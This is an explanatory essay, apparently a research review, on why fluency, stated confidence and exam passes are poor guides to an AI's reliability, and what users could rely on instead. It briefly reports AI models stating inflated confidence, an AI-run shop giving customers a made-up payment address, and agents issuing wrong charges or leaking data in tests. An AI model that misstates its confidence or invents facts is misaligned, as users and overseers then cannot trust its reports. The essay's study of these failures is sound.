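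People would probably make a different mistake if the mathematics experiment were repeated today. The best models now make almost no errors on school mathematics, so they would score near 100% at every difficulty level. If people still expected about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, they would no longer overestimate the AI on the easiest problems, and they would badly underestimate it on the hardest. Projection would then lead them to use AI too little for hard mathematics and too much for tasks such as reading a clock, which people find easy but models still often get wrong.

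Some newer evidence points to a related projection, of preferences rather than competence. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user in a series of decision problems. Their predictions were much closer to what people chose on average than to what GPT-4o chose. This suggests that people still based their expectations of a newer AI on themselves, but it doesn't show that they misjudged which tasks it could do.

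People can also misjudge AI on tasks it does well. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied 24 simple tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. Participants predicted that a chatbot would save them 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved 7.5 seconds, a saving that could be due to chance. On the easier half of the tasks, people who used the chatbot took 10 seconds longer than those who worked alone, because writing a request and reading the reply took longer than doing the task. People did not make this mistake about human help, which they expected to save only about 11 seconds, so they don't treat AI simply as another person. They seem to combine a human sense of which tasks are easy with a belief that machines are fast.

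Using the chatbot didn't correct the mistake. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with or without the chatbot, then let them choose whether to use it for two more easy tasks. Those who had started with the chatbot chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone would have been faster.

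Feedback may explain the difference from the delegation task. In that task, people learned after every choice whether it had been right, and after 60 such results most of them used the AI for the right problems. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, people who used the chatbot did not see how long the same task would have taken them alone, so they could not compare the two times. Ordinary users usually lack feedback too. They see the AI's answer but not the one they would have reached without it, and for many questions nobody tells them which was right.

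## Do fluency, confidence and exam passes signal competence in an AI?

Users who can't check an AI's answer may judge it by how well it reads, how sure it sounds and whether the model has passed a professional exam. These cues carry some information about people's competence, and experiments have tested whether they also help distinguish an AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

### Fluent and detailed explanations

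People usually become fluent in a subject by working in it, but LLMs learn fluency directly from text. They can also generate a hundred words supporting a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones by a model's explanations. Each participant read 40 of the model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers also recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer, which ordinary users don't see. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate or probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

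| Model | Model's internal probability | People who read the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 78% | 59% |

The models' internal numbers predicted fairly well which answers were right, but little of that information reached the people who read the explanations.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in both right and wrong answers. But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, at 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

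Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50 to 55% of the whole set right. People who expected a model's usual performance would have looked overconfident. The length result doesn't have this problem, since each question appeared with explanations of every length.

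Explanations don't always make people more confident. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, and at 5.78 and 5.70 with two different kinds of explanation. They weren't rating the AI's answers, so an explanation could make an AI seem more reliable without making people surer of their decisions.

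Good writing is also becoming a weaker sign of competence in people. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an online freelance marketplace that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. A letter tailored to the job had been a sign of an able worker. After the tool arrived, the correlation between tailoring and getting an employer's reply fell by 52%, and employers gave more weight to workers' past jobs. The fall was larger among experienced employers, so people can learn to discount a cue that has become easy to produce. But these employers could look up a worker's history, whereas chatbot users rarely have a record of how the chatbot did on similar questions.

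### Stated confidence

Confident people tend to have better evidence. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* describes experiments in which pairs of people had to agree on an answer. Those with strong evidence spoke first almost three times as often as those with weak evidence.

The link between sounding confident and being correct can be weak in people, though. In *Vocal cues to eyewitness accuracy are detected by listeners*, people rated how confident witnesses sounded. Correct statements averaged 5.44 and incorrect ones 5.00, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a correct statement sounds more confident than an incorrect one only about 56% of the time, which is no better than people did with the chatbots' explanations.

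An LLM can also state its confidence, but *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this is just more text, because the model has learned how people express confidence, not how often it is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one pattern in a model's internal numbers tracked fairly accurately whether its answer was right, while its stated confidence depended on a different, almost unrelated pattern. When the researchers steered the stated confidence to match the internal estimate, calibration improved by a factor of four to seven. This is some evidence that stated confidence fails partly because it doesn't reflect information the model has.

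How well stated confidence predicts accuracy depends on the model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence in its answers at about 98 out of 100 but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on ordinary material and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. A user who has learned how much to discount one model's stated confidence therefore can't apply the same discount to another's.

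Models can misjudge their chances by much more on hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It estimated its chances at 61.7% on average and settled 10.3%. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), was 0.351. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

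Choosing the problems with the highest estimates exaggerates the model's overconfidence. Even if the estimates are right on average, some will be too high and others too low, and the highest ones are more likely to be too high. But users will face the same effect if they ask a model which of several jobs it can do and then give it those jobs. The model was also much better at mathematics than at assessing itself, since it settled a tenth of a list of open conjectures, which is impressive.

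In weaker models, stated confidence is least accurate where a user most needs it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models that got 16 to 29% right on questions with ten options, where guessing gets 10%. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. The worst cases combined near-certain stated confidence with internal probabilities spread over many answers.

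*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models didn't always improve on older ones. Several models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and saying so. Scores generally improved with larger models and longer reasoning, however, and two models scored better than the human tester. Only one person was tested, but the result suggests that poor calibration isn't a permanent feature of LLMs.

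### How people respond to hedging

Experiments suggest that users mostly follow an AI's tone rather than correcting for its overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each step up in certainty raised people's confidence in the answer, across models and types of question. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's confidence in their decisions rose by about 0.25 points out of 7 when the AI was more certain, but by only about 0.14 when its advice was correct.

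Without special instructions, LLMs may hardly hedge. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that the default answers in its study lacked words such as "might" and "possibly".

An AI's confidence can make people overconfident even when its answers help them. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes a group who answered questions alone and then saw an LLM's answer and its stated confidence. Their accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.9%, but their own confidence rose more, from 68.5% to 84.5%, so their overconfidence grew from about 6 percentage points to about 15.

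Hedging would help if it appeared in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people took turns with an AI on a task and could accept or reject what it did. When the researchers added hedges to exactly the turns on which the AI was wrong, people accepted 34% of its errors instead of 59%, and their acceptance of correct turns barely changed. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, only 69% of them fell on errors. Acceptance then fell by about 16 points on the errors it flagged and about 18 points on correct turns, and either fall could be due to chance. The experiment was small, with 36 wrong turns to hedge, but it suggests that people respond to hedges in much the same way whether the AI is right or wrong.

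Even well-placed hedges don't necessarily lead to better answers. Steyvers and colleagues simulated an honest AI by keeping only the cases in which the tone of the explanation matched the model's internal probability. People became better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate, because they seldom knew enough to find a better one. When people rejected the model's answer in the multiple-choice experiments, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A hedge is most useful to someone who can ask an expert or look up the answer.

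### Why a short exam can certify a person

In people, exam results do predict competence at work. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links doctors' poor results in postgraduate exams to later professional sanctions. It also describes a 2014 American study by Norcini and colleagues, in which doctors who had trained abroad and had lower licensing exam scores had higher death rates among their patients a decade later. The effect on patients can only be modest, because many other things matter. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* attributes only 5% of the variation in the risk of death to differences between doctors, and 12% to differences between hospitals.

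An exam covers a tiny fraction of what a doctor might face, so its value depends on an assumption about the person taking it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, state this assumption formally. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions S is a keystone if it is the smallest set for which the following is true of every f in F_h:

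if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept, because no human misunderstanding gives those answers. As an invented example, suppose people understand "haiku" in only three ways, and an examiner could ask about four three-line poems.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 syllables, no rhyme | 5-8-5 syllables | 5-7-5 syllables, rhymed | 7-5-7 syllables |
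|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | No | Yes | No | No |
| Any short poem of three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The examiner needs to ask only about the 5-8-5 poem, since every person who answers "no" has the correct interpretation. But an LLM might answer in ways that no person would. Of the 16 possible sets of answers to the four questions, eight include the right answer about the 5-8-5 poem, and only one of those eight is right about all the poems. A correct answer about the 5-8-5 poem is therefore much weaker evidence that an LLM has the correct interpretation.

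Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human exams are valid for LLMs if LLMs can misunderstand concepts only in the ways people do. They use the term "potemkin understanding" for cases where a model passes the exam but misinterprets the concept. Their condition is stricter than necessary, because an exam would also work if LLMs had misunderstandings that people don't have, as long as none of these led to the right answers on the exam. Researchers can therefore test whether an exam works for LLMs.

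### Models that can define but not apply

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They first tested whether each model could define a concept, reasoning that a person who can define a haiku clearly almost certainly understands haikus. The models then had to classify examples as fitting the concept or not, produce an example that met given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

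The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they made mistakes with concepts they had defined correctly.

| Model | Judging examples | Producing an example | Editing an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Average of all seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The paper gives a rate of 0.55 for judging examples because it doubles the error rate so that random guessing counts as 1. The table shows the rates before doubling. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't follow it and, when asked, recognised that they didn't.

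*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't prove understanding in people either. It also points out that the test had no human comparison group. Both objections are fair, though Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer the first, because requiring several correct uses as well as a definition improved the models' later performance only modestly. Their only answer to the second is a set of examples that they think no person who understood the concept would get wrong. The post speculates that people would do better than the models. Without human scores, the experiment shows that a good definition is an unreliable sign of skill in these models, but not how much more reliable it is in people.

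Newer models have a similar weakness. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested models on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, in which a solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. They also asked models to use the rule in five other ways, such as writing a program for it, spotting examples that broke it and repairing a faulty example.

| Model | Solved the usual puzzle | Passed all five other tests |
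|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% |

Part of the drop is expected, because a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues also don't report how people would do on the five tests. The change in the models' ranking is more informative than the drop. Anyone who chose by the usual score would prefer MiniMax to Kimi, although Kimi passed all five other tests almost twice as often.

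Beger and colleagues also report cases in which a model wrote a correct program for a rule but got another question about the rule wrong. These cases matter because the model had evidently worked out the rule and still failed to use it. In these cases, the wrong answer agreed with the model's own program only about 21% of the time, but that low figure is unsurprising, since a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct program.

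### Medical exams and medical advice

People who rely on an exam also assume that the person who passes it can use what they know with a patient. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 people in the UK and three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Doctors wrote ten descriptions of a patient's symptoms and circumstances. Participants imagined being the patient, consulted one of the models or whatever source they would normally use, then named the relevant conditions and chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

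| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Model, while talking to a participant | About 69% | Not measured |
| Participant's answer after using the model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model chose the right level of care about as often as those who used other sources, mostly internet searches and health websites. But the group without a model had 1.76 times the model users' odds of naming a relevant condition.

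Most of the failure to name conditions arose in the conversation. About 26 points were lost before the model made a suggestion, often because people left out important symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and the person added more later in only seven of those. At least another 34 points were lost between the model's suggestions and the participant's answer. Some of this second loss comes from the scoring, which required only one correct condition. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, while the models had suggested 2.21, so participants had fewer chances to be right.

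The models were partly responsible for both losses. Doctors learn to ask about symptoms a patient hasn't mentioned, so a model that doesn't ask lacks part of a doctor's skill. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

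For the level of care, the models' own errors mattered more. The models were wrong in about 44% of cases even with the full description, and conversation added at least another 12 percentage points. So better communication alone would not have made them safe advisers on whether to call an ambulance.

Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 licensing exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of the people who used it for that condition were right. An exam question supplies the relevant facts, whereas a patient has to decide which ones to mention. Newer models would probably do better on the exam, but it is unclear whether their users would too. Real patients might describe their own symptoms better than participants described symptoms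 they had read about, or worse if they were frightened.

### An exam pass is still some evidence

An exam can be useful without proving understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample of the same kind. Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. In the puzzle experiment, models passed all five tests 7 to 19 percentage points more often than they would have if the results had been independent. A model that doesn't know the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage could hardly give good advice about one, so failing a medical exam is a good reason not to use a model for medical advice.

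A pass is less informative, especially when nearly every model passes. In the definition test, an extreme case, the seven models gave 224 definitions and got only about 13 wrong, so a correct definition did almost nothing to distinguish one model from another. Those 13 cases are also too few to show whether models did worse on concepts they had defined wrongly, which we would need to know to judge whether a correct definition was evidence of skill.

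The medical study has a similar limit. Exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models, but all three models were good enough to pass most of the time. A narrow range of scores makes an exam look less predictive than it is, as happens when a study includes only workers an employer has already selected. Bean and colleagues didn't include a model that clearly failed, so their results leave open whether models that pass do better in practice than models that fail. But the results are evidence against using exam scores to choose between models that have passed, or to predict how often a patient who uses one will get the right answer.

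## What could users go by instead of human cues?

If a chatbot's manner and exam results are poor guides to whether its next answer will be right, users need evidence of how well it does tasks like their own. The value of that evidence depends on how uneven the AI's abilities are, and an economic model describes this relationship fairly precisely.

### The value of knowing where an AI is reliable

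In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans imagines all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answer at certain points scattered along the line and estimates everything in between from the nearest points on either side. For a task at distance a from the point on its left and b from the point on its right, the expected squared error is

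error = a × b / (a + b)

The error is zero at either point and largest halfway between them. Its average over a gap is one-sixth of the gap's length. Relying on the AI for a task gives the user

payoff = 1 − error / q

and doing without it gives 0. The number q is the largest error the user can tolerate, so it is small for a nurse working out a dose and large for someone writing a limerick.

Gans compares the AI to a bridge whose pylons are the known points and whose planks sag more the longer they are. In his example, spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, so the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing walks 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. An inspector who used the unweighted average would wrongly approve the bridge for a user whose limit is 6 metres. A benchmark can mislead in the same way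 if it gives a wide gap no more questions than a narrow one. If the known points fall at random, with λ of them per unit of length, the average error users meet is 1/(3λ), twice the error for a gap of average length.

A limit of 6 metres corresponds to q = 1. Relying on the AI for everything then yields 0.2 × (1 − 2/6) + 0.8 × (1 − 8/6), or about −0.13 per task. A user who can see the pylons and crosses only the short spans gets 0.2 × (1 − 2/6), or about +0.13. Knowing where the same AI is reliable turns a loss into a gain. Doubling the number of pylons also helps. The average span underfoot falls to 3.4 metres, below the limit, so relying on the AI for everything yields a gain even though the longer spans still take up 80% of the way.

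This is a theory without data, and it assumes that users see the true risk of each task and that their tasks are spread evenly along the line. LLMs get the most practice on what is common in their training text, and people probably ask mostly about common things. Users' tasks may therefore fall mostly where the pylons are close together, and the AI could do better in use than the model implies.

Without a map of what a system can do, users have to learn by trying. Gans shows that this can be quick for a narrow routine but is slow for open-ended work. People who avoid the tasks an old version failed also won't discover that a new version can do them. Gans assumes that new versions never get worse at anything, but the next two versions after GPT-5 did worse than GPT-5 on the car wash question.

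### Testing on one's own tasks

Users can get the most direct evidence by testing a model on their own work. If the model fails each task independently with probability p, its chance of completing n tasks without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a model that fails 5% of the time, the chance of 60 successes in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. After 60 tasks without an error, a user can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 5%. If the model makes any errors, the user needs more trials to establish the same bound with the same confidence.

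| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 10% of the time | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Fails less than 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Fails less than 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

How reliable a user needs an AI to be depends on how much harm its errors do. If one wrong answer does as much harm as 50 right ones do good, the AI is worth using only if it fails less than about 2% of the time. Establishing a failure rate that low takes about 150 trials without an error.

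The trials also have to resemble the work, so a random draw from last month's jobs is better than a set of hard ones. Ten rewordings of one job are not ten independent trials. A run with no errors can still hide a weakness on a less common kind of job. If six of the 60 jobs involve a foreign currency, getting all six right is compatible with an error rate of 39% on such jobs.

Someone also has to know the right answers. *How can we tell good AI from bad?*, a Financial Times column syndicated in The Straits Times, describes the worst case as a task that AI seems to do easily but that people find hard to check. One example is structural calculations that seem fine but are for a building that will collapse in the first storm. Checking 150 of those properly could cost more than the AI would save.

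The evidence that testing improves decisions is indirect. In Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation task, most people learned from 60 marked results to give the AI only the hard problems. But the researchers did the marking, and there were only two kinds of problem to tell apart. Ordinary users have to mark the results themselves and work out which tasks belong together. They also have to start testing again when a new version of the model comes out, although a firm that has kept its test tasks and answers can easily rerun them if a program can do the marking.

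### Forecasting from what a task demands

Nobody can test a model on every kind of task, so it would help to predict its success on tasks it has never done. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) scores each question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and understanding other people's beliefs. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might score 4 for understanding beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning. An LLM assigns the scores from written rubrics that people can also apply.

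The researchers ran 15 models on 16,108 questions, each scored for how much it demands on several scales. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If its abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, it will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is too low. Like the ability model, this method compares ability with difficulty, but it doesn't assume that there is only one of each.

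A separate program then learned to predict from the scores whether a given model would answer a question correctly. The table shows how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones.

| Questions to predict | Right answer ranked above wrong one |
|---|---|
| From the same tasks the program learned from | 84% |
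| From tasks left out of its training | 81% |
| From whole benchmarks left out of its training | 75% |
| Any, using only the model's average score | 50% |

The average score does no better than a coin toss because it gives every question the same chance of success.

Suppose a model is wrong 15% of the time, and a user doesn't give it the 20% of tasks it is forecast to be least likely to get right. If the forecasts follow bell curves, an accuracy of 84% in the table means that the user avoids about 60% of the errors, and the error rate on the remaining tasks falls to about 7%. At 75%, the user avoids just under half the errors, and the rate falls to about 10%. Such forecasts are useful for sorting work, but not nearly accurate enough for tasks where a hidden mistake does serious harm.

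The study, which Nature has since published according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, shows better prediction but doesn't test whether people who see the forecasts delegate better. The strongest model it covered was o1, an early reasoning model. The forecasts' accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks dropped most for models that reason at length, the kind that now leads. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to training questions that covered too few combinations of demands and included too few very hard ones.

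The method works better than individual testing when models are updated often. Each new model has to answer the questions only once, and the program then trains in about four seconds on a laptop chip. One organisation could do this for everybody.

### Warnings and refusals

A model can also forecast its own reliability by showing how uncertain it is or by declining to answer. In Gans's terms, it can warn users about the long spans or give no answers there. The warnings help only if they separate right answers from wrong ones, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee. A model that is right 80% of the time and labels every answer "80% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell which answers to check.

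The form of the warning also matters. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions using prepared LLM answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty. The others saw the same answers with uncertainty shown as a single percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each step of the argument, or highlighting on the words the model had given a low probability.

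Highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often, possibly because most words were not highlighted and so looked reliable, although a model can assign high probability to its wording and still be wrong about the facts. The single percentage and the diagram did not increase agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also did fewer internet searches and followed fewer of the links provided. None of the displays reliably made people more accurate, though the questions may have been too hard for any display to help.

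Less outside checking is bad when errors are hard to detect, because searching is one of the few ways a layperson can catch a confident mistake. The researchers did not choose answers for the quality of their uncertainty estimates. That is realistic, but better estimates might have worked better. Even with better estimates, no real system could place its warnings as precisely as in the experiment where hedges fell exactly on the AI's errors.

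*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises controlled studies of other aids. Access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can raise trust even when the sources barely support the claim. Having people think before they accept advice, for example by answering first, may reduce overreliance but takes more effort. An impersonal interface also reduced overuse in the delegation task.

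Refusal is simpler for users because they have no percentage to interpret, but it means the AI does less of their work. A model that refuses everything makes no mistakes, so Gans suggests reporting the share of tasks an AI accepts alongside its value to users on those tasks. His calculation of the benefit assumes that the AI refuses the right tasks and that users lose nothing when it does. The second assumption is true for a lawyer who can draft a contract herself, but less true for a client who can't afford a lawyer.

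Both remedies come with the product, so users don't have to relearn them after every update. They do have to find out whether answers marked "90% sure" are correct as often in the new version as they were in the old one.

### Teaching people where a model fails

Users could instead learn a model's weaknesses before they start using it. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) proposed having people practise on selected examples, on the theory that each example changes their view of the AI only for similar cases. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) tested lessons that describe in plain language when to rely on an AI and when not to.

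In one test on road images, people and an image-recognition program were each right about 79% of the time. People who used the program without the lessons did slightly worse, at 77.2%. The lessons raised their accuracy, but practice alone did not raise it significantly. In another test, on exam questions, GPT-3.5 was about 20 points more accurate than people. People who used it got about 75% right with or without the lessons.

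In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined why earlier lessons about LLM errors had fallen short. They first checked whether LLMs have weaknesses common enough to teach, counting a kind of question as a weakness if the model got at least a third of them wrong. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5 had five such weaknesses, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, and GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Both models therefore had weaknesses that could be taught, but automatic methods were uneven at finding them, and the method used for the earlier lessons did poorly.

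They also questioned the measure of success. In their own experiment, lessons made people better at predicting when an LLM would fail, but not more accurate when working with it. People who rightly distrust an answer still have to find a better one, which would explain why lessons worked on road images, where people were as good as the program, but not on exam questions. Training didn't improve the BCG consultants' decisions on the brand case either.

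Lessons also go out of date. At least four of GPT-3.5's five weak kinds of mathematics problem no longer met the threshold for weakness in GPT-4o. Users who had learned the old list would have avoided giving GPT-4o problems it had become better at, which is the trap Gans describes. GPT-4o's errors were also more scattered, so even someone who learned its one weak kind of problem perfectly would have avoided only about a ninth of its errors. This seems likely to get worse as models improve. Lessons about rare failures that are hard to detect would be the most valuable, but they are the hardest to write because someone has to find the failures first.

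### Reliability scores for agents

An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by changing a booking or issuing a refund, sometimes without anyone reviewing each step. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to score agents on more than average success. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks.

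| Property | How they test it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times | Modest in all models, and often no better in larger ones |
| Robustness | Reword instructions, make tools fail, change data formats | Most models cope with failing tools, but many are sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Ask the agent afterwards how sure it is | Calibration improved, but confidence separated successes from failures better on only one of the two sets of tasks |
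| Safety | Have an LLM look for broken rules and rate their severity | Fewer violations in recent models, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

The score for consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at the task. An agent that always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. An agent that succeeds at every task in three runs out of five scores 0.04. Both have an average success rate of 60%, but only the first agent's failures are predictable. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score is useful only next to accuracy.

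Over two years of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability. The evidence comes from only two sets of tasks, each run with one harness, and the safety ratings depend on an LLM's judgement. Rabanser and colleagues also note that an organisation could raise its scores without fixing the underlying failures.

One study of AI agents recommends that organisations set minimum test scores before an agent moves from a trial to real use, with stricter ones if nobody will review its work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, but it would be unacceptable working alone. The study doesn't test whether managers make better choices when they have these scores. Organisations can repeat the tests automatically for each new version, but running the 165 assistant tasks five times each takes 825 runs, and testing with reworded tasks or tool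 failures adds more.

Severe errors are the hardest to capture in a score. The safety score is 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity, which ranges from 0.25 for the mildest kind to 1 for the worst. An agent that leaks customers' data in 1 task out of 100 scores 0.99, the same as an agent that breaks a minor rule in 4 out of 100. So the researchers leave safety out of the overall reliability score and treat it as a separate limit. But the test has only 130 runs, five for each of 26 customer service tasks, and a violation that occurs once in 1,000 runs would most likely never appear.

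## Can an AI be trusted on the grounds on which we trust a competent person?

Nobody expects a bookkeeper or a surgeon to be perfect, so it seems reasonable to call an AI trustworthy enough once it is as trustworthy as a competent person. But this standard could mean several things. A competent person makes few errors, makes most of them on tasks that others also find hard, and rarely makes a disastrous one. These traits usually go together in people, so nobody has to say which one they rely on, but an AI can have one without the others.

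### Fifty errors in a thousand tasks

Suppose a clerk and an AI each process 1,000 insurance claims and get 50 wrong. The clerk's errors all fall among the 100 claims that people find hardest. The AI's errors fall evenly across all 1,000, so only about 5 are among those 100.

| | Clerk | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors a supervisor finds by checking the 100 hardest claims | 50 | About 5 |
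| Errors that remain | 0 | About 45 |
| Claims the supervisor must check to find every error | 100 | 1,000 |

The AI is as trustworthy as the clerk if that means having the same error rate, but far less trustworthy if it means making equally predictable errors. Both make 50 errors in 1,000 claims, but the clerk's errors all fall among the 100 hardest claims, while the AI's could be anywhere. If a check costs 1 unit and a missed error costs 10, the supervisor can catch all the clerk's errors by spending 100 units to check the hardest claims. A check on the AI finds an error only one time in 20, so it costs 1 unit and saves half a unit on average. It is therefore cheaper to check none of the AI's claims and lose 500 units to its errors. To be as cheap to use as the clerk, the AI would have to make only 10 errors in 1,000 claims, a fifth as many as the clerk.

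Real people and real models are less extreme. Clerks also make mistakes on easy claims, and models tend to do somewhat worse on questions people find hard, as they did on the Korean entrance exam. If half of the AI's 50 errors fell among the hardest 100 claims, the same check would find 25 of them.

People also miss errors on easy tasks because they don't think to look for them. *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk by Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, describes a small shop at Anthropic that a Claude model managed. The model chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers. But it passed up $100 for drinks that cost $15, sometimes gave customers a made-up payment address, and sold metal objects at a loss because it had not looked up their cost. A manager who had hired a person able to run the shop would be unlikely to check whether that person knew their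 own payment address.

An AI and a person with the same error rate can also do very different amounts of damage. If an AI and a clerk each make 50 errors, and every error costs £100 except one of the AI's, which destroys a database worth £1 million, the AI does about 200 times as much damage. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan uses the cost of errors to explain why AI tools that write research reports have been more useful than agents that shop online. A reader can correct a bad paragraph before using it, whereas a bad purchase costs money at once. He thinks benchmarks alone capture this difference poorly.

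Toner adds that some users face people who want their AI to fail. Armies do, as do companies whose systems are open to the public, but scientists using AI in their own lab do not. If each of an attacker's attempts has an independent 5% chance of producing an error, 50 attempts will produce at least one error 92% of the time. A clerk would probably become suspicious long before the fiftieth attempt, but a chatbot that starts every conversation afresh has no record of earlier attempts.

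What trust requires depends on the job. If an editor will read a draft translation in full, knowing the AI's error rate is probably enough. A supervisor who checks only part of the work also needs to know where errors are likely to be. An agent that acts without review should make no more errors on average than a competent person, and its worst errors should be no more serious.

### Human cues without a human structure

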